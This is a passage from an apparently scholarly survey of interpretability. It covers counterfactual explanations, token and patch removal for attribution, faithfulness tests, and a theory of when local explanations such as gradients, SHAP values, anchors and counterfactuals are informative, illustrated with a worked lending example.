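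The side effects could also help her. If she puts 60% of any extra income into savings, raising her income to 0.9 raises her savings to 0.56 and her score to 0.504. She then gets the loan with half the rise in income given in the counterfactual. The explanation is correct about the model in both cases, but it doesn't cover how her income affects her savings.

Wachter and her co-authors acknowledge that their method treats the features as independent. They argue that counterfactuals are still useful for helping people check their data for mistakes. If the lender recorded the applicant's savings as 0.5 when they were really 0.65, correcting the record changes only that input, so the counterfactual shows what the model would decide with the correct data. They also argue that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and to explain to the public. Neither defence helps someone who wants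 advice on what to do.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan objected in 2020 that counterfactual explanations assume each change to a feature corresponds to something a person can do. They also criticised comparing features by their spread in the training data, because that spread doesn't show how hard each feature is to change. If savings vary widely between applicants, for example, a large increase counts as a small change even for someone who has nothing left to save.

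Researchers in algorithmic recourse look for actions that would change a decision. Karimi and colleagues do this with a causal model. They choose an action and work out its effects on the other features before applying the decision model. For the applicant who saves 60% of her extra income, this approach would recommend an income of about 0.9. For the one who pays for a course, it would account for the lost savings and reject the plan.

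Such advice can be wrong if the causal model behind it is wrong, and data on income and savings alone may not show which influences the other (see the section on missing features). Excluding features that nobody can change doesn't solve the problem either. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a feature that seems changeable may stand in for one that isn't. For instance, years of employment can carry much of the same information as age, and a young applicant can't gain 20 years of employment before she applies again.

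## Words and image patches: what counts as removing a feature

Words in a film review can't be changed by small amounts the way an applicant's savings can. Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Pixels can change in small steps, but a single pixel means little to a person viewing the image. A doctor wants to know whether a model relied on a whole region of a scan, and testing that requires a version of the scan without the region.

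Text and images have no obvious value for "absent". Black is a colour, so a model may treat a black patch as evidence for some diagnosis. Anyone who explains these predictions has to choose a substitute for absence, and that choice determines the query points.

### Ways to remove a word or a patch

| Removal method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delete the token | A shorter text, often ungrammatical |
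| Insert a mask, padding or unknown-word token | A text of the same length with a symbol that ordinary text lacks |
| Set the token's embedding to zero | A list of numbers that usually matches no token |
| Mask the attention | The original input, but the network ignores the removed positions |
| Blacken, grey or blur a patch | An image with a flat or smeared area |
| Fill the gap with a generative model | A plausible text or image with new content |

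Researchers often combine these methods. For models that take both images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs parts of the image and replaces words of the question with padding tokens.

A short invented review, "funny and not bad", shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model gives it a 0.90 probability of being positive. Removing "not" lowers the probability to 0.60, removing "funny" lowers it to 0.80, and removing "and" leaves it at 0.90. Each word's credit is the resulting drop in probability.

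Suppose we insert a mask token that was absent from the model's training data, and that this token lowers the probability by a further 0.20 wherever it appears. Alternatively, we could fill the gap with a language model and average the resulting probabilities. In "funny and ... bad", the language model fills in "not" 90% of the time and otherwise words like "very", which give a probability of 0.60. In "... and not bad", it fills in "funny" only 10% of the time and otherwise neutral words, which give 0.80.

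| Word | Delete | Untrained mask token | Fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| funny | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| and | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The decisive word is "not" when words are deleted, but "funny" when a language model fills the gap. When the mask token replaces words, even "and" seems to matter.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposed the fill-in method because replacing tokens with zeros produces sentences unlike the training data. The method is conditional replacement applied to one word at a time, and it has the same drawback. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a classifier that compares pairs of sentences, one of which was "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." BERT, the language model used to fill the gaps, gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997 and "air" 0.9877,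 so both words got almost no credit. Their credit stayed near zero when the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer three times. The low credit therefore reflects how predictable the words are, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, remove a prompt token by averaging the response's probability over every token in the vocabulary that could replace it. They weight this average by the explained model's own probabilities. The token's credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to this average. This avoids a second model, but a token that the rest of the prompt makes obvious will still get little credit.

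### What unfamiliar inputs do to a model

Crude replacements can distort a prediction even when they cover nothing important. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacken irrelevant patches of a brain scan in which a network had correctly detected a tumour. The prediction flips to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An explanation based on such comparisons would count those patches as evidence of a tumour. Across many scans, the errors are biased towards "healthy" and so don't cancel out.

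Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that replacing the features caused the change in the network's output. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, whereas its response to an unfamiliar symbol depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine a model that learns to classify single words. If we remove a word by replacing it with a mask token, every explanation depends on the model's output for that token, which no training example influenced.

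Hase and his co-authors also compared five removal methods on two text datasets, using ten trained copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Mask tokens and attention masking reduced accuracy the least. Zeroed embeddings lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens, and averaging over a language model's suggestions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The researchers treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the inputs are. This is doubtful for suggested words, because they can add evidence of their own. For example, "Funny and very bad" is normal English, but a model should rate it differently from the original.

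The amount removed matters too. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, deleting one word reduced accuracy by 1 to 5 points, depending on the dataset. Accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points on LIME's altered copies, which lack about half the words.

### Gradients between words

Computing a gradient doesn't require choosing how to remove a word, but a language model's score has no gradient with respect to the word itself. The model first looks up each token's embedding in a table, and *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) points out that this step is typically not differentiable. Software therefore takes the gradient with respect to the embeddings.

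In the standard version of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers, so each token gets 768 derivatives. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the common practice of reducing these to one score by taking the Euclidean length of the vector they form. Hase and his co-authors add them up instead. If an embedding had two derivatives, 3 and −4, the length would be 5 and the sum −1. The length doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction, and large derivatives with opposite signs can cancel in the sum.

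BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so almost every point in the 768-dimensional embedding space corresponds to no token. A gradient describes the model only in a small ball around a word's embedding, and that ball contains no other words. The gradient may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens if someone replaces "not" with "very".

Integrated gradients have a similar problem, because the straight line from the baseline to a word's embedding runs through points that represent no text. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) bends the path so that its points lie close to real words. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses points that represent no text. A token can't be divided, so to keep a quarter of one, the method multiplies its embedding by 0.25. This allows a second network to learn by gradient descent which words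 to highlight.

In generated text, each new token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already generated. Suppose an answer depends half on prompt word A and half on an intermediate result, which itself depends entirely on prompt word B. Adding up only the direct effects of the prompt gives B no credit. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass credit back through the intermediate tokens, so A and B each get half. Their method sets negative influences to zero and assumes that influence adds up linearly. It improved existing methods' scores by up to 40% on average. Some of those scores come from tests that alter the prompt.

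### Circular tests

Researchers also use removal to test an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it represents the model's behaviour. A deletion test removes features from highest attribution to lowest and plots the model's confidence. A smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better. In *FRInGe* (2026), "removed" means blurred, with each pixel replaced by an average over a square about a tenth as wide as the image's shorter side.

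Two related tests score a selected set of words R:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Higher comprehensiveness scores and lower sufficiency scores are better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In the invented review, suppose "funny" alone scores 0.85 and "not" alone scores 0.50. "Funny" then has the better sufficiency score (0.05 against 0.40), but "not" has the better comprehensiveness score (0.30 against 0.10). Shanklin et al. trace the conflict to an ambiguity in the explanation, which could mean either that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to support it.

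After choosing a test, we must also choose how it removes words, and that choice can favour explanations that remove words the same way. Kim and colleagues reported that their fill-in method beat simpler ones on a deletion test that replaced words with BERT's top suggestion. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on film reviews and added a test and an attribution method that both delete words without replacing them.

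| Test (lower is better) | Fill-in attribution | Deletion attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with BERT's suggestion | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Delete words | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each attribution method scored best on the test that matched it, much as Han and colleagues had found for methods that add noise or set features to zero. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on deletion and insertion scores. Good scores therefore show that the training worked, but they aren't independent evidence that the attributions are faithful.

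Unfamiliar inputs can make good scores too easy to get. Hase and colleagues tried random search, which draws sets of words at random and keeps the one with the best score. With the same computing budget, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On a dataset of sentence pairs, it found small sets of words that made the model about 1.5 percentage points more confident than the full text did. For models trained on incomplete texts, the best sets it found lowered confidence by 15 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that it is easier to push a model to extreme confidence with inputs unlike those it was trained on.

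### Retraining and other repairs

One remedy is to retrain the model after removing the features, so that incomplete inputs resemble its training data. The best-known version, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-ranked words from every example, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy suggests that the explanations had found more important words.

Pham and colleagues ran ROAR on film reviews, using a model with an original accuracy of 92.6%. Accuracy fell to 89.2% when 10% of the words were removed at random, to 74.6% when the top words by deletion attribution were removed, and to 76.2% when the top words by fill-in attribution were removed. Both methods clearly beat random removal, but the small gap between them was no longer statistically significant when more words were removed. ROAR also scores a large set of explanations together, so it can't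 show whether an individual explanation is right. It also tests newly trained models, which may learn to use clues that the original ignored.

Hase and his co-authors instead train a single model on each complete text and a copy with most of its tokens removed at random, both with the same label. The extra training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points. It also removed most of the differences between removal methods. Researchers can then test individual explanations, but only for the model with the extra training.

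Sridhar and colleagues fit a linear correction to the network's outputs, without changing the network, so that predictions for masked inputs match those for the originals. The correction takes little compute, and it improved the sufficiency scores of LIME and SHAP on brain scans. Some improvement was likely by construction, because sufficiency scores are higher when masked inputs keep the original prediction, and the correction is fitted to produce that match. The fitting includes masked copies in which the tumour is covered.

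### How much the removal method changes the verdict

In *ICE* (March 2026), Basu and Chakraborty measured this effect in seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using four English tasks with 500 examples each. They ranked tokens by gradients or by the model's attention weights, kept the top 20%, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, excluding tokens that hinted at a label. An explanation's win rate is the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that preserve the prediction less well than the explanation's tokens do, so a random ranking would average about 50%.

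In the paper's example, the explanation of "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" is the pair "gorgeous" and "seductive". This explanation's win rate is 92% with deletion but 68% with replacement, which produces "gorgeous a seductive an". The table gives some measured win rates for attention.

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
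| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

Changing the removal method moved five of 28 combinations of model and task across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence. On short texts, the median gap was only 1.7 points. The comparison with random tokens may be more useful. With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than chance. Fourteen of these were gradient-based, and they often picked out function words at the start of a sentence.

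Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. They say replacement keeps inputs close to the training data, but it can produce text such as "gorgeous a seductive an", which is not ordinary English. The two methods could therefore also agree because both produce strange text.

A different bias affects "soft" tests, which use the attributions as probabilities. If a word has an attribution of 0.81, the sufficiency version keeps its embedding 81% of the time and otherwise sets it to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that methods with higher average attributions keep more words, and can therefore score better without ranking the words any better. They raise the attributions to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same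 expected share of words. For attributions of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, the expected share is 42%. Taking square roots (α = 0.5) gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which raises the share to 60% without changing the order.

In tests on Llama and Mistral models, the paper's own attribution method did well on the comprehensiveness version, but no method dominated on sufficiency. The adjustment equalises how much text the model receives, but removed words are still replaced with zeroed embeddings, which have all the problems of unfamiliar inputs.

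*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) compared four removal methods on breast MRI scans. The researchers trained a network to classify scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, then ran deletion tests on 116 scans. "Black" and "white" were values outside the range of any test image, and "minimum" was the darkest value in each scan. The table compares a random order of patches with two of the seven explanation methods they studied. Lower numbers are better.

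| Removal method | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Minimum | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, neither explanation method was clearly better than a random order, probably because any black patches disrupted the network. Both were far better than random with attention masking. Poolpol and his co-authors say the ranking of methods depends strongly on the removal method, but their deletion results support this only weakly. The same two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, ranked highest every time, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The removal method had a much larger effect on whether the test separated good explanations from random ones. The study covers one network, which classified only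 57% of the scans correctly.

### Training on the inputs used for explanation

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose making removal part of a model's training from the start. They argue that an attribution is valid only if the model has trained on the kind of altered input that defines it. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing texts in which a mask token has replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all. The model therefore learns that a mask token means there is no information at that position. A word's attribution is the drop in the output's score (before conversion to a probability) when the mask token replaces the word.

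Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was within roughly 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Large models can therefore train on masked inputs and remain competitive, but like robust training, this doesn't explain models already in use.

Even when the inputs are familiar to the model, it is also unclear what a word's credit should mean. A model that handled masked text perfectly would, in effect, average over the words that could fill the gap, as conditional replacement does. It would infer "hot" from "air balloons", so masking "hot" would barely change its output, and the word would again get almost no credit.

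## When an explanation rules out any model behaviour

A local explanation summarises the model's outputs at its query points as a few numbers, a rule or a single example. The refused applicant has to infer from this summary what the model would do with other people, or with her if she saved more. How much she can infer depends on the explanation and on which models she considered possible before she saw it.

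Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, built a mathematical theory around this dependence, starting from a conjecture that only simple models can have useful local explanations at every input. A post on a statistics blog, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), had raised a similar worry about Shapley values. An extension of these values that also reports interactions can reproduce a model faithfully if it covers interactions as large as any in the model. But the more interactions it reports, the harder it is to interpret.

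### Which models remain possible

The theory starts from a function class, the set of models that the reader considers possible before seeing the explanation. It could contain all linear models, all decision trees with at most three levels of splits, or every function that has a gradient. Learning the applicant's score narrows the class, and the explanation may narrow it further:

F_predict = all models g in the class with g(x0) = f(x0)

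F_explain = all models g in F_predict for which the same explanation would be correct

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model in F_predict, making F_explain smaller than F_predict. The tautological explanation, which only repeats the score, is trivial, and so is any explanation produced without using the model.

This requirement is weak. The first section listed four formulas that all give the applicant a score of 0.40. The table shows which of them remain possible after each of four explanations of the lender's decision.

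| Formula | Gradient (0.5, 0.8) | SHAP values 0.15 and 0 | Approval at (0.857, 0.584) | Anchor "savings at most 0.5", precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 · x2 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| x1/2 | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| 0.8 · x2 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| 0.40 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |

The anchor is useless by this table's standard, but the applicant cares about decisions, not formulas. If the gradient rules out a model that gives everyone 0.40 but leaves one that gives practically everyone 0.40, she still doesn't know whether the lender refuses everybody.

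An informative explanation therefore has to rule out some combination of outputs. The test uses n other inputs drawn at random from the data distribution. The explanation is informative for this n if, with positive probability, some model in F_predict returns a combination of outputs for these inputs that no model in F_explain returns. This standard reverses the ranking in the table. For a reader who considers decision trees of any depth possible, only the anchor is informative among the four explanations.

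This definition comes from the revised version of November 2026, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* The 2025 version compared the Rademacher complexity of the two sets, which measures how well a set of models can match random labels:

R_n = the average, over random inputs xi and random signs σi of +1 or −1, of the largest value of (1/n) · Σ σi · g(xi) that any model g in the set achieves

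A set with one model has a complexity of zero, because the random signs cancel out on average. A set that can fit any labels with scores between −1 and 1 has a complexity of 1. Under the old definition, an explanation was informative if F_explain had a lower complexity than F_predict. Every such explanation is also informative under the new definition, but some explanations are informative only under the new one. If scores have no upper limit, both complexities can be infinite, and the explanation is then not informative under the old definition even when it rules out some patterns.

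Linear models show why the definition refers to n. The score and the gradient together determine a linear model completely, so the gradient is informative. The refused applicant's SHAP values leave the weight on savings undetermined. Her income's value of 0.15 fixes the weight on income at 0.5, but her savings are exactly average, so their SHAP value is zero whatever their weight is. Changing that weight can produce any score for one other applicant, but not any combination of scores for two, so the SHAP values are uninformative for n = 1 and informative for n = 2.

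A small class of models doesn't guarantee that an explanation is informative. Even for trees with only three levels of splits, the gradient is non-trivial but uninformative, because it rules out only trees that split exactly at the applicant's values. Prior knowledge can also make an explanation redundant. If the applicant already knew both weights of a linear model, she could work out the constant term from her score, and the gradient would add nothing.

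Günther and colleagues prove one theorem for each of four methods. In the table, depth means the number of levels of splits in a tree.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable models, even with a limit on the gradient's length; polynomials of any degree | Models with limits on the gradient's length and on how fast it changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
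| SHAP values (marginal) | Trees of unlimited depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of unlimited depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous models; differentiable models | Trees of limited depth; models with a limit on how fast the score changes |
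| Strong counterfactual | – | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous models; differentiable models |

### Gradients

To prove that an explanation is uninformative, it is enough to take any model g in F_predict and any finite sample of other inputs, and build a model that agrees with g on the sample but has the explanation that the reader received. For gradients, a tiny ripple does this:

g̃(x) = g(x) + (1/k) · sin(k · (∇f(x0) − ∇g(x0)) · (x − x0)) · φ(x)

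The function φ equals 1 at the explained point x0 and falls smoothly to 0 before it reaches the nearest sampled input, so the ripple changes no sampled output. The ripple is zero at x0, so it leaves the score there unchanged, but its slope there equals the difference between the gradient the reader received and the gradient of g. We can make the ripple as small as we like by increasing k.

Suppose g is the constant 0.40 and k is 1,000. At the applicant's point, the new model has the gradient (0.5, 0.8), the same as the lender's formula. But all its scores are within 0.001 of 0.40, and nobody gets a loan. The ripple in the section on gradients had the same form.

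Limiting the gradient's length doesn't prevent this, though Günther and colleagues first thought it would. The gradient can still change direction over an arbitrarily short distance. Restricting the class to polynomials doesn't help either, since a polynomial of high enough degree can match any finite set of scores and have any chosen gradient at x0. The 2025 version proves that gradients are uninformative even for models that stay within a small margin ε of some linear function.

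A score and gradient can rule out model behaviour once the reader also knows β, the limit on how fast the gradient can change. Suppose β is 1, as for the lender's formula. If the applicant's savings rise to 0.6, any model with this β and her score and gradient must return a score between 0.475 and 0.485. The model 0.8 − x1 · x2 also gives her 0.40 and has a β of 1, but it returns 0.32 at savings of 0.6. The gradient rules out this output, which the score alone would allow.

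The proof uses the same mirror image, 2 · g(x0) − g(x), for a general model. If the gradient gives a slope s > 0 in some direction, the score must stay above its starting value along that direction for any distance shorter than 2s/β. A random input falls in a cone of such directions with positive probability, and the mirror image has scores there that F_explain can't match. A gradient of zero also rules out some behaviour, namely steep changes nearby.

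For savings, s is 0.8, so the guaranteed distance is 1.6 when β is 1, which is longer than the whole scale, and 0.0016 when β is 1,000. The gradient counts as informative in both cases.

### SHAP values

SHAP values average the score over whole slices of inputs, so a small ripple near the applicant can't make them arbitrary. But for ten features, they give only ten equations for 1,023 unknown coalition values, and another applicant chosen at random almost never lies on any of the slices.

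The lending example shows how little the slices constrain the model. A new model could keep the lender's formula only for people with an income of exactly 0.8 or savings of exactly 0.5, who form a cross through the refused applicant. It could score everyone else 0.5 if their savings are below 0.5, and 0 if they are higher. Half of the applicants then score 0.5 and half score 0, so the average is still 0.25. The averages along the two lines are also unchanged, as are the applicant's SHAP values of 0.15 and 0. But the new model approves the half of the population with the lowest savings and refuses almost everyone else.

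For trees of unlimited depth, the general proof goes as follows:

1. Draw any number of other applicants. With probability 1, none of them lies on the cross.
2. Put a small box around each one, clear of the cross, and assign it any desired score.
3. Adjust the scores in another rectangle, also clear of the cross, until the overall average is back at its original value.
4. Leave all other scores as they were.

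If scores run from 0 to 1 and the boxes containing the 100 applicants have a combined area of 0.0001, step 2 changes the average by at most 0.0001. In step 3, changing the average score in a rectangle of area 0.01 by at most 0.01 can offset this. The proof requires unlimited depth because each box needs extra splits.

In an additive model, an income attribution of 0.15 means that the income function is 0.15 higher at 0.8 than on average. If the income function can be a tree of any depth, the attribution doesn't constrain the function's value at 0.81. In the proof, all the functions except one stay the same. That one changes in tiny intervals around the sampled applicants' values to give them the desired total scores, and a constant everywhere else restores its average. The SHAP values are therefore uninformative even for a reader who knows that the features don't interact.

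A limit on depth changes this because the tree can make only a few splits. Suppose the reader knows that the model is a tree with a single split. One such tree gives a score of 0.40 to people with an income of at least 0.5 and 0.10 to everyone else. The refused applicant's SHAP values are again 0.15 and 0, and they imply an average score of 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Given only the applicant's own score, someone with an income of 0.81 and savings of 0.51 could still score 0.90, but the split would have to fall in the narrow gap between the two people. Everyone on one side would then score 0.40 and everyone on the other side 0.90, for an average of at least 0.495, which the SHAP values rule out because they imply an average of 0.25.

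The proof for deeper trees extends this idea by placing so many people with alternating scores close to the applicant that the tree needs all its splits there. This fixes the scores further away, and the people and scores can be chosen so that those more distant scores give the wrong average.

### Data on a diagonal

SHAP values can be uninformative even for a simple class of models if the features depend on each other. Günther and colleagues show this with models that return one score for each cell of a known grid.

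Suppose the grid divides the lender's square into ten columns and ten rows, and applicants are spread over the whole square. A sample with one person in each of the 99 cells other than the refused applicant's determines every score, and therefore the average score. If that average differs from the one implied by the SHAP values, the sample's scores and the SHAP values cannot both occur, so the SHAP values are informative.

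Now suppose that everyone's savings equal their income, so only the ten cells on the diagonal contain people. An applicant's SHAP values with marginal replacement depend on the 19 cells in her column and row, and 18 of these are empty. By changing the scores in the empty cells, we can give her any SHAP values that some model in the class produces, without changing any real person's score. The SHAP values are then uninformative for samples of any size.

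This result assumes that the reader already knows the average score, which the theorem sets to zero for all models in the class. Otherwise the SHAP values would reveal the average over the diagonal, and a sample with a person in each of the other nine occupied cells could contradict it. That average is the only thing about real applicants that SHAP values can reveal here, since the rest reflects scores for people who don't exist.

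### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor describes a box that usually contains a substantial share of the population. If the rule has no exceptions, it is informative for trees of any depth. For example, "savings at most 0.5" covers half of all applicants, and a single approved applicant among them would contradict it.

If the rule has exceptions, what it rules out depends on where they can be. "Income at most 0.8" has a precision of 0.919, so the exceptions make up 6.5% of all applicants. A deep enough tree can approve any 1,000 people whom the rule covers and still leave the precision at 0.919. It puts each person in a box with an area of 0.00001, which uses up 1% of the population, and places the remaining 5.5% of exceptions elsewhere under the rule. A tree of limited depth can't scatter its exceptions so freely, and the proof for SHAP values works again with precision in place of the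 average.

In this theory, an anchor therefore counts as exception-free only if its precision is exactly 1, so even 0.999 is not enough. The standard anchor search only establishes, with high probability, that the precision is at least 0.95, so showing that an anchor it finds has no exceptions requires further proof.

A weak counterfactual gives the label of one extra point. Trees of unlimited depth and continuous or differentiable models can fit any finite set of points, so they can fit that one as well, and weak counterfactuals are therefore uninformative for them.

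In a tree of limited depth, the counterfactual uses up a leaf. Suppose again that the tree has a single split, refuses the applicant at (0.8, 0.5) and approves (0.857, 0.584). It can't also approve someone at (0.75, 0.42), because a single split can't separate the applicant from people on both sides of her. A tree with ten levels of splits, however, has up to 1,024 leaves. The applicant, the counterfactual and 1,022 other people can each have their own leaf, so any combination of decisions about those 1,022 people is still possible. The counterfactual becomes informative only for samples of 1,023 or more other people.

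A limit L on how fast the score can change also makes a weak counterfactual informative, provided the reader learns its score as well as its label. Everyone within (score − threshold)/L of the counterfactual must get the loan. For the lender's formula, L is √2. The point (0.857, 0.584) is almost on the threshold, so it guarantees approval only within a distance of less than 0.001. An approved applicant at (0.9, 0.7) has a score of 0.63, which guarantees approval within 0.092. A counterfactual well beyond the boundary requires a larger change but guarantees approval over a larger region around it.

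A strong counterfactual is informative even for the three rich classes because it guarantees that nobody closer than the counterfactual gets a different decision. For the refused applicant, this guarantee covers the 3.2% of people within 0.101 of her. But it must hold in all directions. If the search finds the smallest change to a single feature, it rules out approvals only along lines through the applicant, and a random person almost never falls on those lines. Günther and colleagues show that such a counterfactual is again uninformative for rich classes.

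### Several explanations at once

With one exception, the negative results still hold if a regulator asks for explanations of any finite number of decisions. Matching the gradients at different points takes a separate ripple for each, and the ripples fit into neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The crosses for several sets of SHAP values together still contain practically nobody. Any finite number of weak counterfactuals still gives only a finite set of points to fit.

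If a model's trees can have unlimited depth, a plot of SHAP values for thousands of applicants is uninformative about the model's behaviour between the plotted points, even if the values form a neat curve. To read the curve there, the reader has to assume that the model doesn't jump.

Overlapping anchors are the exception. The revised version notes that two imperfect anchors can combine into a perfect one, whereas the 2025 version said that a set of uninformative explanations is always uninformative. In the lending example, "income at most 0.8" predicts a refusal with a precision of 0.919 and a coverage of 0.8. For another refused applicant, with an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.7, a valid rule is "income at most 0.8 and savings above 0.625", with a precision of 0.783 and a coverage of 0.3. The exceptions to each rule make up 6.5% of all applicants. Since the first rule covers everyone the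 second covers, all the exceptions to the first must have savings above 0.625. The lender therefore refuses practically everyone with an income of at most 0.8 and savings of at most 0.625, which neither rule establishes by itself.

### Objections to the framework

Günther and colleagues argue that a local explanation restricts which models could have produced it, because all practical methods inspect the model's behaviour at inputs other than the one being explained, and that behaviour influences the explanation. This is their reply to the objection that a local explanation should give the reason for a single decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. They also doubt that anyone could formally judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation in isolation.

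A more serious objection is that trained models are not arbitrary members of a class. No bank would deliberately use a model that approves only people with low savings, except on a thin cross through one applicant's data point. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues accept that a bank may be unlikely to use such a strange decision function, but reply that the applicant can't assume this.

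The reply works for an applicant who knows nothing about the model. It works less well for the developer, who may have limited the depth of the trees or the slope of the network and can therefore start from a smaller class. Knowing that the model fits its training data would help neither of them much. The training data are one more finite set of points, and the constructions above can match them along with the sample. What would help is a guarantee about how the model behaves between the points, and an ordinary explanation doesn't include one. (A later section covers explanations that state a region in which they remain stable, which can make them informative.)

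The earlier case against these explanations relied more on distrust of the provider. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argued that they are unsuitable for meeting the law's transparency aims. The newer theorems also apply when the provider is honest, including when developers examine their own models. They assume that the provider computes every average exactly, so sampling errors can only make the explanations worse.

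The definition also requires an explanation to make a pattern impossible, not just improbable, before the pattern counts as ruled out. Uninformative explanations can therefore still tell us true and useful things about the population. The applicant's SHAP values add up to 0.15, so the average score is 0.25. If scores can't be negative, at most half of all applicants can score 0.5 or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. The chance that the lender approves all of 20 randomly chosen applicants is then less than one in a million, but under the definition this outcome is still possible. Likewise, an anchor with a precision of 0.919 correctly shows that the lender refuses 91.9% of the people it covers.

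The 2025 version concludes that local explanations reveal nothing tangible unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. That goes further than the theorems, which don't rule out statements about shares and averages. But such statements are of limited use to the applicant. She wants to know what would happen to her with savings of 0.65, and an average over the population doesn't settle the score at any single point other than her own. (The next section covers a theorem about guessing the model's response to such a change from an attribution.)

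The theory can also undervalue an explanation, because it gives no weight to inputs that have zero probability. For example, the smallest single-feature change that gets the applicant a loan is an increase in savings from 0.5 to 0.625. This counterfactual is uninformative for rich classes because it constrains the model only along lines on which almost no other applicant lies. But if she plans to save more while her income stays the same, she will move along one of those lines. The explanation then shows her that any smaller increase in savings would be too little, although it doesn't guarantee that a larger one would be enough.

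In other cases the theory is too permissive, because it only distinguishes explanations that rule out something from those that rule out nothing. A gradient that constrains the score over a distance of 0.0016 counts as informative, and so does a counterfactual that first rules out a pattern among 1,023 people. Günther and colleagues accept this because they regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and they leave measuring the amount of information to future work. The definition also does not specify what a reader learns or how to extract it. They consider this an advantage for their negative results, which hold however someone interprets the explanation.

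Finally, the theorems concern tables of numerical features, and most assume that the data have a probability density, so exact values almost never recur. The 2025 version notes that the mathematics also covers images as lists of numbers, but it doesn't examine what the results mean for them. The density assumption often fails even for ordinary tables, because many features take only a few values. If all the features are yes-or-no answers, a large enough sample can contain every possible input, just as it could contain every cell of the known grid. SHAP values then become informative for any class of models, provided the score alone doesn't determine the average. With ten yes-or-no features, the argument requires a sample of at least 1,023 people, one for each combination of answers other than the applicant's.

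## Predicting the model's response from an explanation

The refused applicant's savings have a SHAP value of zero because they are exactly average, but raising them from 0.5 to 0.625 would get her the loan. Someone who took the zero to mean that saving more wouldn't help would give her bad advice.

Researchers make this kind of inference too. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, and found that researchers read attributions as directions of influence in 75.4% of them. It classed 42.5% of the papers as containing problematic interpretations. It questions, for example, the claim that positive SHAP values "indicate that the variable has a facilitative effect" on the outcome. Sarpong and Commey list another unsupported reading from published papers, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the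 feature's attribution.

The lender's formula contradicts both readings. The SHAP value of an applicant's savings is

φ2 = ½ · (x1 + 0.5) · (x2 − 0.5)

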